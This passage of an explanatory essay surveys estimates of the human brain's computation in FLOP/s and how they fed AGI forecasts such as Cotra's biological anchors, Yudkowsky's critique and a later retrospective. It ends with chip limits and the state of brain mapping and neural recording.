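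A real synapse sometimes releases no chemical when a spike arrives, and when it does, the effect rises and fades over several milliseconds. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allows 40 FLOP for this rise and fall. Carlsmith uses a range of 1 to 100 FLOP per spike, which includes Sarpeshkar's 40 and leaves some room for complications he may have missed.

The result is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, or 5 to 50,000 times the computation of the 100-billion-weight language model described earlier.

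Many earlier estimates also fall between 10¹² and 10¹⁷, but they are not independent of one another. Carlsmith points out that nearly all of them multiply the number of synapses by firing rates and differ mainly in the numbers they use, so a flaw in that method would make nearly all of them wrong.

### When a neuron fires

A model also has to calculate when each neuron fires, which can take about as much computation as simulating the synapses. There are at least a thousand synapses for every neuron, but a synapse needs updating only when a spike arrives, about once a second or less. A simulation may have to check a thousand times a second whether each neuron is about to fire.

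The cost depends on the model of the neuron. The simplest is the unit in many artificial networks, called a ReLU, which passes on its total input if that is positive and otherwise gives zero. The Izhikevich model uses two equations and can reproduce many of the firing patterns of real neurons, such as firing that slows down under a steady input. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, a classic of neuroscience, describes the flows of charged particles that produce a spike. Carlsmith works out what each would cost for the whole brain:

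| Model of the neuron | FLOP per time step | Length of step | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1 | 10 ms | 100 | 10¹³ |
| Izhikevich | 13 | 1 ms | 13,000 | about 10¹⁵ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley | 120 | 0.1 ms | 1.2 million | about 10¹⁷ |

He treats the Izhikevich model as a reasonable default and suspects that the Hodgkin–Huxley model is more detailed than necessary, partly because simple models often predict real neurons well. In one experiment on a living brain, a model with little more than a firing threshold predicted 90.5% of the activity of a neuron that relays signals from the eye.

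That is encouraging, but nobody knows how accurate such a prediction has to be. You might use statistics to predict the volume, pauses and turn-taking of a conversation and still be unable to produce a meaningful sentence. Many of the successful tests also used cells in a dish, or fed current directly into the cell body, bypassing the branches where a neuron normally receives its input. Researchers may also have published successes with simple models more readily than failures.

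### Learning and slower signals

So far the synapses in the model have fixed strengths. Carlsmith's budget also has to cover learning, which changes them.

Some of the changes that occur in the brain during learning are too rare to add much computation. In adult mice, only 3% to 5% of the tiny spines on which many synapses sit appeared or disappeared over two weeks. Existing synapses can change in strength much faster. The computation needed to model those changes depends on the brain's learning rule, which nobody knows. If it resembles the standard method for training artificial networks, including learning would roughly double the computation needed to run the model. A family of models in which each synapse has several internal variables, some fast and some slow, might need up to 30 times as much computation as a model with one number per synapse. Their designers hope that the slow variables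 will preserve old memories while the fast ones store new ones. Language models face the same problem in continual learning, where they must learn new things without losing what they learned before.

Carlsmith guesses that 1 to 100 FLOP per spike through a synapse would cover learning as well, so he leaves his range unchanged. He considers this one of his largest uncertainties. Several of the experts he consulted thought such figures reasonable, but the neuroscientist Konrad Kording argued for counting ion channels, the pores that let charged particles through a neuron's membrane, instead of synapses. There are far more ion channels than synapses, so if the brain adjusts them individually as it learns, Carlsmith's estimate for learning is much too low.

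The brain also has signals other than spikes. Neurons release neuropeptides, relatively large molecules that drift through the space between cells and influence whole groups of them. Glia, the brain's other cells, are about as numerous as neurons and may process information too. In zebrafish, glia called astrocytes seem to track evidence that the fish's actions aren't working and then make it change its behaviour.

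Carlsmith accepts that such signals matter but doubts that they add much to a compute budget that already covers the spikes, because most of them are slower, less precisely targeted or less frequent. For example, a neuron may have to fire several hundred times to release a single packet of neuropeptide. This argument is plausible but not conclusive, since a slow process could still be very complex.

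### The assumptions that matter most

The number of synapses and the average firing rate can each change the mechanistic estimate by about a factor of ten, and the FLOP per spike can change it by a factor of a hundred. Counting computation per time step instead of per spike makes a bigger difference. Some simulations update every synapse at every time step, whether or not a spike has arrived. With one-millisecond steps, that means 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ updates a second, at least a thousand times the number of spikes arriving at synapses. Carlsmith thinks a well-designed model could skip the synapses where no spike has arrived.

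The answer depends most on the assumption about how much a neuron computes internally. The three models in the table differ by a factor of 10,000, and an elaborate model of a single cell would raise the total by about another factor of 10,000. Estimates that don't start from neurons can help show whether such a model is plausible.

### Scaling up from the eye

Another approach is to find a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, measure how much computation the computer uses, and scale that up to the whole brain. Carlsmith's summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), calls this the functional method. The best-known example starts with the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye that processes images before sending them on.

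The roboticist Hans Moravec assumed that the retina detects edges and motion, and he estimated that a computer could do this with 10⁹ calculations per second. The brain is between 10³ and 10⁶ times as large as the retina, depending on whether we compare them by weight, number of neurons, energy use or another measure. Multiplying by these factors gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ calculations per second for the whole brain.

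But the retina does more than Moravec assumed. It anticipates where a moving object will be, signals when something expected fails to appear, and adapts to different levels of light. More recent neural networks predict the output of the retina's cells better than some simpler models, and running them for the whole retina might take 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. The same scaling gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s for the brain.

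The two figures differ by at least a factor of 10,000, although both describe the retina, which is well studied. Moravec's figure may be too low because it leaves out some of what the retina does, and the networks' figure may be too high because their designers were aiming for accurate predictions, not for the least computation. The retina is also less adaptable and more specialised than most of the brain, so neither figure is a good guide to the rest.

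A second version of the method uses the visual cortex. A network called EfficientNet-B2 needs about 10⁹ FLOP to sort a picture into one of 1,000 categories. People can recognise about ten images a second, and the network would need 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to match that speed.

People still recognise images more reliably, so Carlsmith multiplies this by 100 in his middle estimate, which gives 10¹² FLOP/s for human-level recognition. He then assumes that recognition takes up 1% of the visual cortex. The visual cortex has perhaps 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons, so recognition would use 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain. Dividing 10¹² by those fractions gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for the whole brain.

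With other inputs, he gets estimates from 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷. This matches the mechanistic range well, but the match is weak evidence because two of the inputs are, in his words, "very made-up". It mainly suggests that the mechanistic range isn't far too low, since the estimate rises well above 10¹⁷ only if recognising an image uses a tiny part of the brain or current networks are much further from human performance than they seem.

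Carlsmith also mentions two estimates of the brain's computation based on how fast it moves information, although he hasn't checked them. The computer scientist Paul Christiano compared the brain with a V100, a graphics chip that performs up to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, and found that the chip moves information at least as well. That would suggest the brain performs 10¹⁴ FLOP/s or less. The research group AI Impacts used the typical ratio of communication to computation in supercomputers and got 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

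### A limit from energy

The brain runs on about 20 watts, and physics limits how much computation that power can support. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat, equal to Boltzmann's constant times the temperature times the natural logarithm of 2. At body temperature, about 310 kelvin, this is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 310 × 0.693, or about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Twenty watts is 20 joules per second, so a brain that wasted no energy could erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second.

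To convert erasures into FLOP/s, we need to know how many bits each FLOP erases. An ordinary computer erases information when it adds two numbers, because it keeps the sum and loses the originals. If each FLOP erases one bit, the limit is 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. With eight-bit numbers and eight erasures per FLOP, it is about 10²¹ FLOP/s. The multiplying circuits in actual chips erase several hundred bits per multiplication, for which Carlsmith gives a limit of about 10¹⁹ FLOP/s.

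All three limits apply to a computer that runs on 20 watts and performs ordinary FLOP, but the brain doesn't perform ordinary FLOP. In theory, any computation, however complicated, can be done while erasing hardly any bits. If the brain worked that way, a normal computer might need far more than 10²¹ FLOP/s to match it. The energy limit therefore limits the required FLOP/s only if the brain uses at least the energy of erasing one bit for every FLOP that a computer would need to match it.

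Several experts told Carlsmith they were confident that the maximum number of bits the brain could erase per second is far higher than the FLOP/s needed to match the brain. One argument is that the brain uses much more energy than the theoretical minimum. A 1998 study by Simon Laughlin and colleagues estimated that neurons and synapses use 10⁵ to 10⁸ times the minimum energy for each bit they handle. If that is true of the whole brain, it can handle only about 7 × 10¹³ to 7 × 10¹⁶ bits per second on 20 watts. It would be surprising if a system handling so few bits did the work of 10²¹ FLOP every second, although bits and FLOP measure different things.

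Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s will more likely than not be enough to match the brain, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed. The experts he interviewed were not a representative sample, and he thinks his selection process may have favoured people with low estimates.

### Computation in the branches

The computer scientist Tim Dettmers made the best-known case for a much higher figure, arguing in 2015 that the brain needs at least 10²¹ FLOP/s. His argument is about dendrites, the branching fibres through which a neuron receives most of its input. Dendrites can produce spikes of their own, which can strengthen signals in neighbouring branches before anything reaches the cell body. In simple models, dendrites only carry signals to the cell body. Dettmers compares a single neuron to a small image-recognition network.

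There is good evidence that dendrites are very active. Carlsmith reports that in one set of recordings from live animals, they produced five to ten times as many spikes as the cell bodies. This activity is probably useful, since the brain uses so much energy on it.

Dettmers calculates the total as follows:

8.6 × 10¹⁰ × 200 × (10,000 × 5) × (5 × 50 × 5) ≈ 10²¹

Dettmers bases his estimate of the brain's computation on 86 billion neurons and 200 updates per second. His formula includes 10,000 synapses per neuron, each over the last five time steps, and 50 dendrites with five branches each, also over five time steps. Dettmers considers the result a lower bound because it leaves out the proteins and genes that also change how a neuron behaves.

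Byrnes replied in 2021 that the multiplication makes no sense because it counts a separate calculation for every combination of a synapse and a branch, although each branch has only a small fraction of the synapses. A model could add up the inputs on each branch and pass only the result towards the cell body. For 10,000 synapses and 250 branches, this takes roughly 10,000 + 250 operations instead of 10,000 × 250.

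Byrnes makes a similar objection to the time steps. A simulation can keep a running record of the neuron's state and update it, instead of comparing every recent moment at a synapse with every recent moment on a branch. This removes most of the remaining factor of 25. Most synapses are also idle at any moment, so a model can save roughly another factor of ten by ignoring them. Together these corrections reduce the figure by a factor of about 50,000. Byrnes offers the result only as a reason to reject Dettmers's estimate, not as his own. In December 2025 he wrote that he was more confident in this criticism than ever.

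Carlsmith reports a similar argument from Dario Amodei, who advised Open Philanthropy at the time. Dendrites branch like a tree, which limits how they can combine inputs. A neuron with 1,000 inputs would need 1,010 FLOP if each addition takes one FLOP and the final step that decides the output takes ten. If ten branches each process 100 of the inputs first, the total rises only to 1,120. The argument is weaker for a model that counts FLOP only for spikes, because the branches may need updating even when few spikes arrive. In that case, a hundred or more active branches per neuron could raise the total a hundredfold.

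Carlsmith's survey includes two other estimates of 10²¹, one from counting proteins and one from counting microtubules, the tiny tubes that help give a cell its shape. Since the three estimates come from counting different things, their agreement is probably a coincidence.

### A deep network for one cell

A 2020 preprint by David Beniaguev and colleagues provides better evidence for a high figure, because they tested how complicated a neuron's behaviour is. They started with a detailed computer model of one type of cortical neuron and fed random inputs to its synapses. Then they trained artificial neural networks to predict the cell's voltage and when it would fire, millisecond by millisecond.

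Researchers needed a network with seven layers to reproduce the behavior of a simulated brain cell. When they removed one type of receptor, called NMDA, from the simulated cell, a much smaller network with a single hidden layer was enough. So most of the difficulty came from the way these receptors make inputs interact.

Carlsmith calculates that the seven-layer network needs about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. With one such network for each of 10¹¹ neurons, the brain would need 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, an amount he thinks has less than a 10% chance of being necessary. The true requirement could be even higher if the detailed model leaves out something important about real cells.

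The true figure could also be much lower. Beniaguev and colleagues think a smaller network could probably do the same job, and they published their data so that others could look for one. They also required very precise predictions, and the brain may not depend on such precision. Their network, a first attempt at simplifying the cell, already ran about 2,000 times faster than the detailed model it imitated.

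### Copying a part or doing its job

Byrnes's broader reply to Dettmers is that simulating a component can take far more computation than doing its job. For example, the biological circuits that produce regular rhythms have puzzled neuroscientists for generations, but a programmer can produce a rhythm with a sine function in one line of code. Similarly, a full physical model of a transistor is enormously complicated, but the transistor's job in a computer is mostly to switch on and off.

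Evidence from a few real circuits supports him. About 30 neurons in a crab's stomach produce the rhythms that move the stomach's muscles. Simulated versions with very different synapse strengths produce nearly the same rhythm, so a model doesn't need to copy every detail. In locusts, a neuron that helps the animal avoid collisions seems to use the physics of its dendrites to multiply two quantities, which a computer can do with one FLOP. But Eve Marder, who studies the crab circuit, told Carlsmith that its biology also ensures smooth changes from one rhythm to another, and most models can't reproduce those changes.

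We can replace a part of the brain with something that needs less computation only if we know what that part does, and for most of the brain we don't, which weakens Byrnes's argument. Dettmers adds that evolution has had hundreds of millions of years to make an energy-hungry organ efficient, so he finds it naive to expect engineers to manage with much less computation. However, evolution had to work with living cells and could never redesign the brain from scratch, so the brain may use its cells efficiently and still do more arithmetic than its tasks require.

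On balance, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is a better guess than 10²¹, because the arithmetic behind Dettmers's figure is flawed and the figure from Beniaguev and colleagues is based on the computation used by one unoptimised imitation of a neuron. But 10¹⁵ could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred in either direction. Beniaguev and colleagues have suggested testing whether a single living neuron can learn a task that their seven-layer network can learn, such as recognising handwritten digits. Christiano is very sceptical that it could, but if it did, simple models of the neuron would be missing a great deal of useful computation, which could change the estimate.

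## If computers match the brain's computation, is AGI near?

If 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match a human brain, computers passed that mark years ago. According to Carlsmith, Japan's Fugaku supercomputer could perform about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s in 2020, which is 400 times as much. It was not an AGI, and nobody knew how to program it to be one. Yet several well-known forecasts of when human-level AI would arrive were based largely on when computers would match the brain's computing power.

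### Moravec and Kurzweil

*When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) argued that AI improves about as fast as researchers get access to better computers. Most AI programs from 1960 to 1990 ran at about 1 MIPS (a million instructions per second), so AI's slow progress didn't surprise Moravec. He estimated the brain's computation at 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second, by scaling up from an estimate for the retina.

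Moravec checked this figure against chess. Deep Blue's specialized chips did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. He found it plausible that Garry Kasparov, the champion it beat, could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But nobody had measured that fraction, and a tenth or a hundredth would have sounded just as plausible.

Moravec thought nobody would use a supercomputer just to imitate one person, so he based his forecast on when enough computing power would cost about $1,000. He expected home computers to reach 100 million MIPS (10¹⁴ instructions per second) before 2030. That part of the forecast has held up fairly well. In 2020, ten years before that date, a V100 graphics chip could perform 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and cost about $10,000.

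Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children* had used a lower figure, 10¹³ operations per second, and expected supercomputers to reach it by about 2010. Japan's Earth Simulator was already faster than that in 2002. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) treats 2010 as Moravec's date for human-level AI. Other readers of the book object that 2010 was only his date for the hardware, and that he expected human-level machines nearer 2030.

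The inventor Ray Kurzweil used a figure of 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second for the brain and, in Yudkowsky's account, expected a $1,000 computer to reach that in 2023. In 2020, $1,000 bought about 10¹³ FLOP/s at the V100's price. That was 2,000 times too little, and three years were not enough to close the gap. Kurzweil allowed extra time for software and has long predicted human-level AI for 2029.

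Both men knew that hardware wasn't enough. Moravec imagined factory computers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as a robot's own, that would learn from large training sets and copy the results into every robot. But his date depends on the computation needed to run the finished program, and training can take far more. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, a network that needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify a picture but took about 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, a billion times as much.

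### Cotra's anchors

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a report for Open Philanthropy, Cotra (2020) therefore asked when a project could afford to train a "transformative" model, one whose many copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Transformative AI isn't quite the same as AGI, but a system that matched people at all cognitive work would probably be transformative.

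Nobody knows how much computation such training needs, so Cotra took six guesses from biology, called anchors, and gave each a weight. Epoch AI, in a summary of the report, lists them:

| Anchor | Training should take about as much computation as... | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | a brain performs from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | a brain-sized network needs if feedback takes 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
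| Genome | a network needs if it runs like a brain but has only as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | a brain-sized network needs if feedback takes 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | a brain-sized network needs if feedback takes 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | all nervous systems have performed since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

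The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all six are much too low.

Cotra gives most of the weight to the neural-network anchors. They multiply three quantities: the computation the model performs per second of experience, the seconds of experience in each training example, and the number of examples. A second of experience is the amount of data a person would take in during one second. The length of an example, which Cotra calls the effective horizon, is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse. It might be a second for predicting the next word and years for running a company.

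Cotra assumed that the model would perform about 10¹⁶ FLOP per second of experience, ten times her central figure for the brain, and have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters (weights). If it needs about as many examples as it has parameters, and each example lasts 30 seconds, training would take 10¹⁶ × 30 × 3 × 10¹⁴, or about 10³² FLOP, which matches her short-horizon median. If each example lasted a year, the total would be a million times larger. Cotra called this length, the horizon, her biggest source of uncertainty.

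To turn these totals into dates, she estimated how much computation the largest project could afford each year. She assumed that spending on a training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. She also assumed that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years until it had dropped a millionfold, and that better algorithms would halve the computation required every two to three years.

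The probability for a given year is the share of the weighted distribution that falls within the compute a project could afford by then. For example, the equivalent of 10³² FLOP would cover most of the lifetime anchor's 5% weight, about half of the short-horizon anchor's 15%, and smaller parts of some others. Cotra estimated a 10% chance of a transformative model by 2031, 50% by 2052 and about 78% by 2100.

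### Thirty-two years of computation

The lifetime anchor is the easiest to compare with real models. Thirty-two years is about 10⁹ seconds, so a brain that runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s performs 10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ FLOP by age 32.

Cotra's own figures are higher. She started from about 10²⁷ FLOP and raised the median to 10²⁸, partly because human-made things tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts. Another reason was that a low figure would have implied a good chance that a training run the size of the one for AlphaStar, which only played StarCraft, could produce transformative AI.

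GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP to train in 2020, and Google's PaLM took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ in 2022. Epoch AI's estimates are about 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4 and 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025. The largest models of 2026 have probably used more. The comparison changes a great deal with the figure for the brain:

| Brain's FLOP/s | FLOP in 32 years | GPT-4's training | Grok 4's training |
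|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10²² | 2,000 lifetimes | 50,000 lifetimes |
| 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | 20 lifetimes | 500 lifetimes |
| 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | a fifth of a lifetime | 5 lifetimes |
| 10²¹ | 10³⁰ | 1/50,000 of a lifetime | 1/2,000 of a lifetime |

If the brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, then in about 2022 AI training runs began to use more computation than a brain does in a lifetime. PaLM, a Google language model from 2022, passed that total but could not do most of what an adult can, so matching the brain's total computation was not enough to produce AGI.

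One explanation is that the obstacle is now algorithms rather than hardware. Models trained with hundreds of lifetimes of brain computation still don't keep what they learn on the job, which suggests that developers are using the computation in the wrong way. But comparing training totals leaves out a difference in size. The 100-billion-weight model described earlier runs at about 2 × 10¹² FLOP/s, 500 times less than the brain's estimated 10¹⁵, and the brain has at least a thousand synapses for each of the model's weights. Training such a model takes a lifetime of brain computation only because the model reads far more than any person could.

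Frontier models are probably larger than this, though companies rarely publish their sizes. Holden Karnofsky, then a co-head of Open Philanthropy, predicted on his blog Cold Takes that AI models comparable in size to the brain would probably first appear within a decade or so. Until someone trains a model that large, we can't rule out that current models fall short of AGI partly because they are too small.

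Another explanation is that a lifetime is the wrong measure because a baby is born with a brain that evolution has already designed. The human genome holds only a few billion bits, as Moravec points out, so it can't specify the strengths of 100 trillion synapses one by one. But it could specify the brain's layout, its learning rules and the signals that guide its learning. Even a short learning rule might take an enormous search to find.

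Under the evolution anchor, that search took an estimated 10⁴¹ FLOP, or 200 trillion times as much as training Grok 4. Cotra got this figure by assuming that about 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any time, each computing about as much as a nematode, a tiny worm. The figure is probably much more than engineers would need, because they can reason about what to try next, while evolution works by blind trial and error. AI models also get some of evolution's results without repeating the search, since they learn from text written by people with evolved brains. But the figure isn't a safe upper limit, because it leaves out the compute needed to simulate the world in which those animals lived.

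The brain may also perform far more than 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. A figure of 10¹⁷ wouldn't change much, since training Grok 4 would still have used as much computation as a brain performs in five lifetimes. At 10²¹ FLOP/s, hardware would be a serious obstacle. A million chips performing 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each would need 32 years to match one lifetime of the brain's computation, compared with 17 minutes if the brain performs 10¹⁵. But Carlsmith thinks a requirement that high is unlikely.

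So the most likely explanation is that the algorithms are missing something, possibly something evolution gave the brain. Researchers could find it next year or in thirty years, and we can't predict when by counting FLOP.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who has argued with forecasters about such estimates since the 1990s, thinks AGI forecasts shouldn't be based on biology. The brain runs on about 20 watts, he notes, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive when we can supply 20 watts to a computer, because brains and computers use energy too differently. He argues that they use computation just as differently, and that we take comparisons of computation seriously only because we understand that difference less well.

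Yudkowsky thinks the date of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power AGI would need given that knowledge. Only the available computing power can be read off a graph. Knowledge mostly accumulates, so AGI should need less computing power over time, but nobody knows how fast that need will fall. Estimates that assume today's methods will therefore tend to predict too late a date.

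Yudkowsky also objected to Cotra's assumption that better algorithms halve the computing power AI needs every two to three years. At that rate, the methods of 2006 could have matched any AI system of 2021 by using about 50 times as much computing power. He found this absurd, because in 2006 researchers were only beginning to learn how to train networks with many layers. This is a good objection to using one steady rate for everything, because some new methods can do things the old ones could not do with any realistic amount of computing power.

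Karnofsky's *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* mainly argues that Cotra's report was meant more to bound the date than to pinpoint it. Training one giant model with 2020 methods is an expensive, brute-force route to AI, so AI should arrive by the year that route becomes affordable, and perhaps sooner by a route nobody has thought of. Epoch AI's summary similarly calls Cotra's question a "soft upper bound". This is a reasonable way to use the anchors if training a big enough model would work. But Cotra also published a median of about 2050 as her best guess, so it was fair for Yudkowsky to criticise it as a best guess.

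### Which inputs proved right

Early in 2026, Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compared Cotra's report with five years of data. It relied on a 2025 review by John Crox, who used figures from Epoch AI. Cotra came close on how fast spending would grow and how fast the price of computation would fall, but she left out the growing length of training runs.

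Cotra's large error was in algorithms. She expected them to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, but the actual figure was about 3. With the other factors included, the effective computation available for training grew by a factor of about 10.7 a year instead of the 3.6 she expected. Her main source was a study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 network had halved every 16 months. She assumed a slower rate for transformative AI because researchers couldn't work on it directly, as they could on a narrow benchmark. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on harder tasks, where more room for improvement remains.

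Cotra had warned that she spent the least time on this input, and it was also the one Yudkowsky said nobody knew how to graph. His other main expectation, that a new approach would make the whole calculation obsolete, is harder to judge. According to Astral Codex Ten, no such shift has happened, since training ever larger networks kept working. But reasoning models were arguably a smaller shift of the kind Yudkowsky had in mind.

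When Crox put the newer figures into a later version of the model, its date for AGI moved to 2030. The change shows how much the date depends on the growth rate, but doesn't confirm the forecast. AGI hasn't arrived by most definitions, and nobody has tested whether the biological anchors give the right amount of training.

Fast growth also makes the exact amount of computation in the brain less important. If the required computation is a thousand times higher than expected, AGI comes about five years later when effective computation grows 3.6 times a year, and three years later when it grows 10.7 times. Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety group Apollo Research had criticised the model's forecast as overconfident because it treated inputs such as algorithmic progress as single values instead of ranges. Cotra had given less than a 10% chance to dates that many forecasters now consider likely.

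### Memory and energy

FLOP/s also doesn't measure how much data a computer can store or how fast it can move that data. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, so one chip matches Carlsmith's central estimate for a brain in arithmetic speed. But Moravec allowed one byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, or 100 terabytes in total. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so storing that much data would take 1,250 of them.

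Memory speed is also a problem. A standard language model reads its weights from memory for every token, and an H100 reads about 3 terabytes a second. Even with somewhere to store 100 terabytes, a single H100 would need about half a minute to read them once. AI companies make this more efficient by serving many users with each pass through the weights. Carlsmith mentions that the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich didn't have the 10,000 terabytes he needed to store the synapses in his large brain simulation, so he had to regenerate the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step. An AGI may need much less memory than a copy of a brain, but these examples show that comparing only FLOP/s can be misleading.

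Energy use also depends on whether a machine must match the brain's memory or only its arithmetic. Matching the arithmetic might take one H100, which uses up to 700 watts, 35 times as much as a brain. Matching the memory might take 1,250 of them, which together use up to 875 kilowatts, as much as about 44,000 brains. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity costs seven cents an hour for one chip and about $88 an hour for 1,250, before cooling or the price of the chips. So a machine that needed a brain's full memory might cost as much per hour as a well-paid professional, while one that needed only its arithmetic would cost very little to run.

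A data centre with 100,000 such chips would draw 70 megawatts for the chips alone, as much as 3.5 million brains. H100s at full speed would use about 97 million kilowatt-hours to perform the computation in Grok 4's training, more than 17,000 times the roughly 5,600 kilowatt-hours a brain uses in 32 years. However, a company trains a model once and can then run any number of copies.

### How much better can chips get?

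Chips may not keep getting cheaper and more efficient at the old rate. Moravec had heard such warnings in the mid-1970s, when engineers wrote that chip details could not shrink much below 3 micrometres, and in 1996, when newspapers worried that progress would end within a decade. Chips kept improving past both predicted limits. But Moravec also expected chips to start using quantum interference components within about ten years, and that didn't happen, so his confidence was partly misplaced.

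In December 2025, Dettmers, who had argued for the high estimate of the brain's computation, gave a more specific reason for doubt. A chip spends much of its time and energy moving data, and moving it further takes more of both, so making the arithmetic faster helps less and less. He thinks recent gains came largely from improvements that can't be repeated indefinitely, such as cutting the bits used to store a number from 16 to 8 and then to 4, which can't go much lower.

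Computer chips are still far from the limits set by fundamental physics. An H100 chip uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per FLOP, over 200 million times the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. Even if a FLOP erases several hundred bits, the chip uses several hundred thousand times the minimum. The practical limits Dettmers describes could still stop progress long before chips get close to that minimum.

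If chips stopped improving, AI progress would slow but not stop. Training runs often use much less than their chips' full speed, so better software can get more from the same hardware. More importantly, according to the figures in Astral Codex Ten's review, better algorithms alone made each FLOP about three times as useful every year. But researchers discover better algorithms partly by running large experiments, so that rate might also drop if computing power stopped growing.

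## How much of a brain can be mapped, and can the map be run?

If current AI systems lack something that evolution gave the brain, engineers might get it without understanding it, by copying a brain. A whole brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces a brain's behaviour by reproducing its internal causes at a chosen level of detail. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom, who estimated the computation for such models, also drew up a roadmap for building one. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviews progress since then.

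An emulation needs recordings of what the neurons do, a map of how they connect, and a program that combines the two. A map of all the neurons and synapses in a nervous system, or in a piece of one, is called a connectome. Progress depends heavily on the size of the animal:

| Animal | Neurons | Brain volume | Most neurons recorded at once | Wiring mapped down to synapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | 0.002 mm³ (whole body) | About half | Complete, in about ten animals |
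| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | 0.08 mm³ | About 80% | Whole brain imaged, tracing unfinished |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | 0.04 mm³ | Whole brain filmed, but not cell by cell | Complete, in both sexes |
| Mouse | 70 million | 420–460 mm³ | 1 million, about 1% | 1 mm³, about 0.2% |
| Human | 86 billion | 1–1.4 million mm³ | About 100 with one probe | 1 mm³, about 0.00007% |

### Recording neurons at work

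The oldest method is to put an electrode next to a neuron. Edgar Adrian recorded the pulses of a single nerve fibre this way in the 1920s. A modern probe called Neuropixels, a thin silicon needle with hundreds of contacts, can time the pulses of hundreds of neurons to the millisecond. But it only detects neurons close to the needle, and inserting enough needles to reach every neuron would destroy the brain. Surgeons have used these probes during human brain operations, recording up to about 100 neurons at once for 10 to 20 minutes.

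Calcium imaging covers far more cells. When a neuron fires, calcium rushes into it. Researchers alter the animal's genes so that its neurons produce a protein that glows when it binds calcium, then film the glow through a microscope. One team used this method to follow a million neurons across the surface of a mouse's brain.

The drawback is that this method is slow. With one widely used protein, the glow takes about 60 milliseconds to reach half its brightness and 150 milliseconds to fade by half. If a neuron fires ten times a second, each glow runs into the next. Newer proteins react much faster, but the microscope is also slow, because it scans the tissue point by point. The team that followed a million neurons took only two pictures a second. Scanning more cells leaves less time for each, so the signal gets noisier unless the researchers accept fewer pictures a second.

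Voltage imaging uses proteins that respond directly to the voltage across the neuron's membrane, so it can detect individual spikes. But the signal is much weaker than in calcium imaging. A voltage protein's brightness changes by 2% to 50% for a typical swing in voltage, while a calcium protein's can change by more than 1,000%. The membrane is also thin, so it holds little protein to film. Researchers compensate with brighter light, which damages the cells and usually limits a recording to minutes.

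The zebrafish larva illustrates these choices. It is transparent, and its brain is a quarter of a millimetre thick. Calcium imaging has recorded more than 70,000 of its roughly 100,000 neurons about once a second. Voltage imaging has recorded 200 images a second, but of at most a third of the neurons, and the published data come from a single fish. No method has yet recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal at once while resolving single spikes.

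Most of these animals can't move their heads during the recording, which rules out much of their normal behaviour. A microscope light enough for a mouse to carry can follow about a thousand neurons. The recordings are also short. One project filmed parts of a mouse's visual cortex for nearly 20 hours spread over six days, while a mouse lives for two to three years.

### How deep can a microscope reach?

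Since the 1950s, the number of neurons that researchers can record at once has doubled roughly every five years, and it has grown faster since optical methods arrived. At one doubling every five years, going from a million neurons to a whole mouse brain would take about 30 years, and going from a million to a whole human brain would take about 80.

Physical limits may stop the trend first. Zanichelli and colleagues draw on a 2013 analysis by Adam Marblestone and colleagues of the limits on each recording method. Brain tissue scatters light, which restricts imaging of single cells to the outer 1 to 1.5 millimetres. The microscopes that see deepest use infrared light, which penetrates further than visible light. Each infrared photon carries less energy, so a fluorescent protein must absorb two or three almost simultaneously to glow, which is likely only where the beam is focused. These microscopes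 still reach only about 1.3 millimetres. A cube with the volume of a mouse's brain would be about 7.5 millimetres on each side, and a human brain is about 93 millimetres high.

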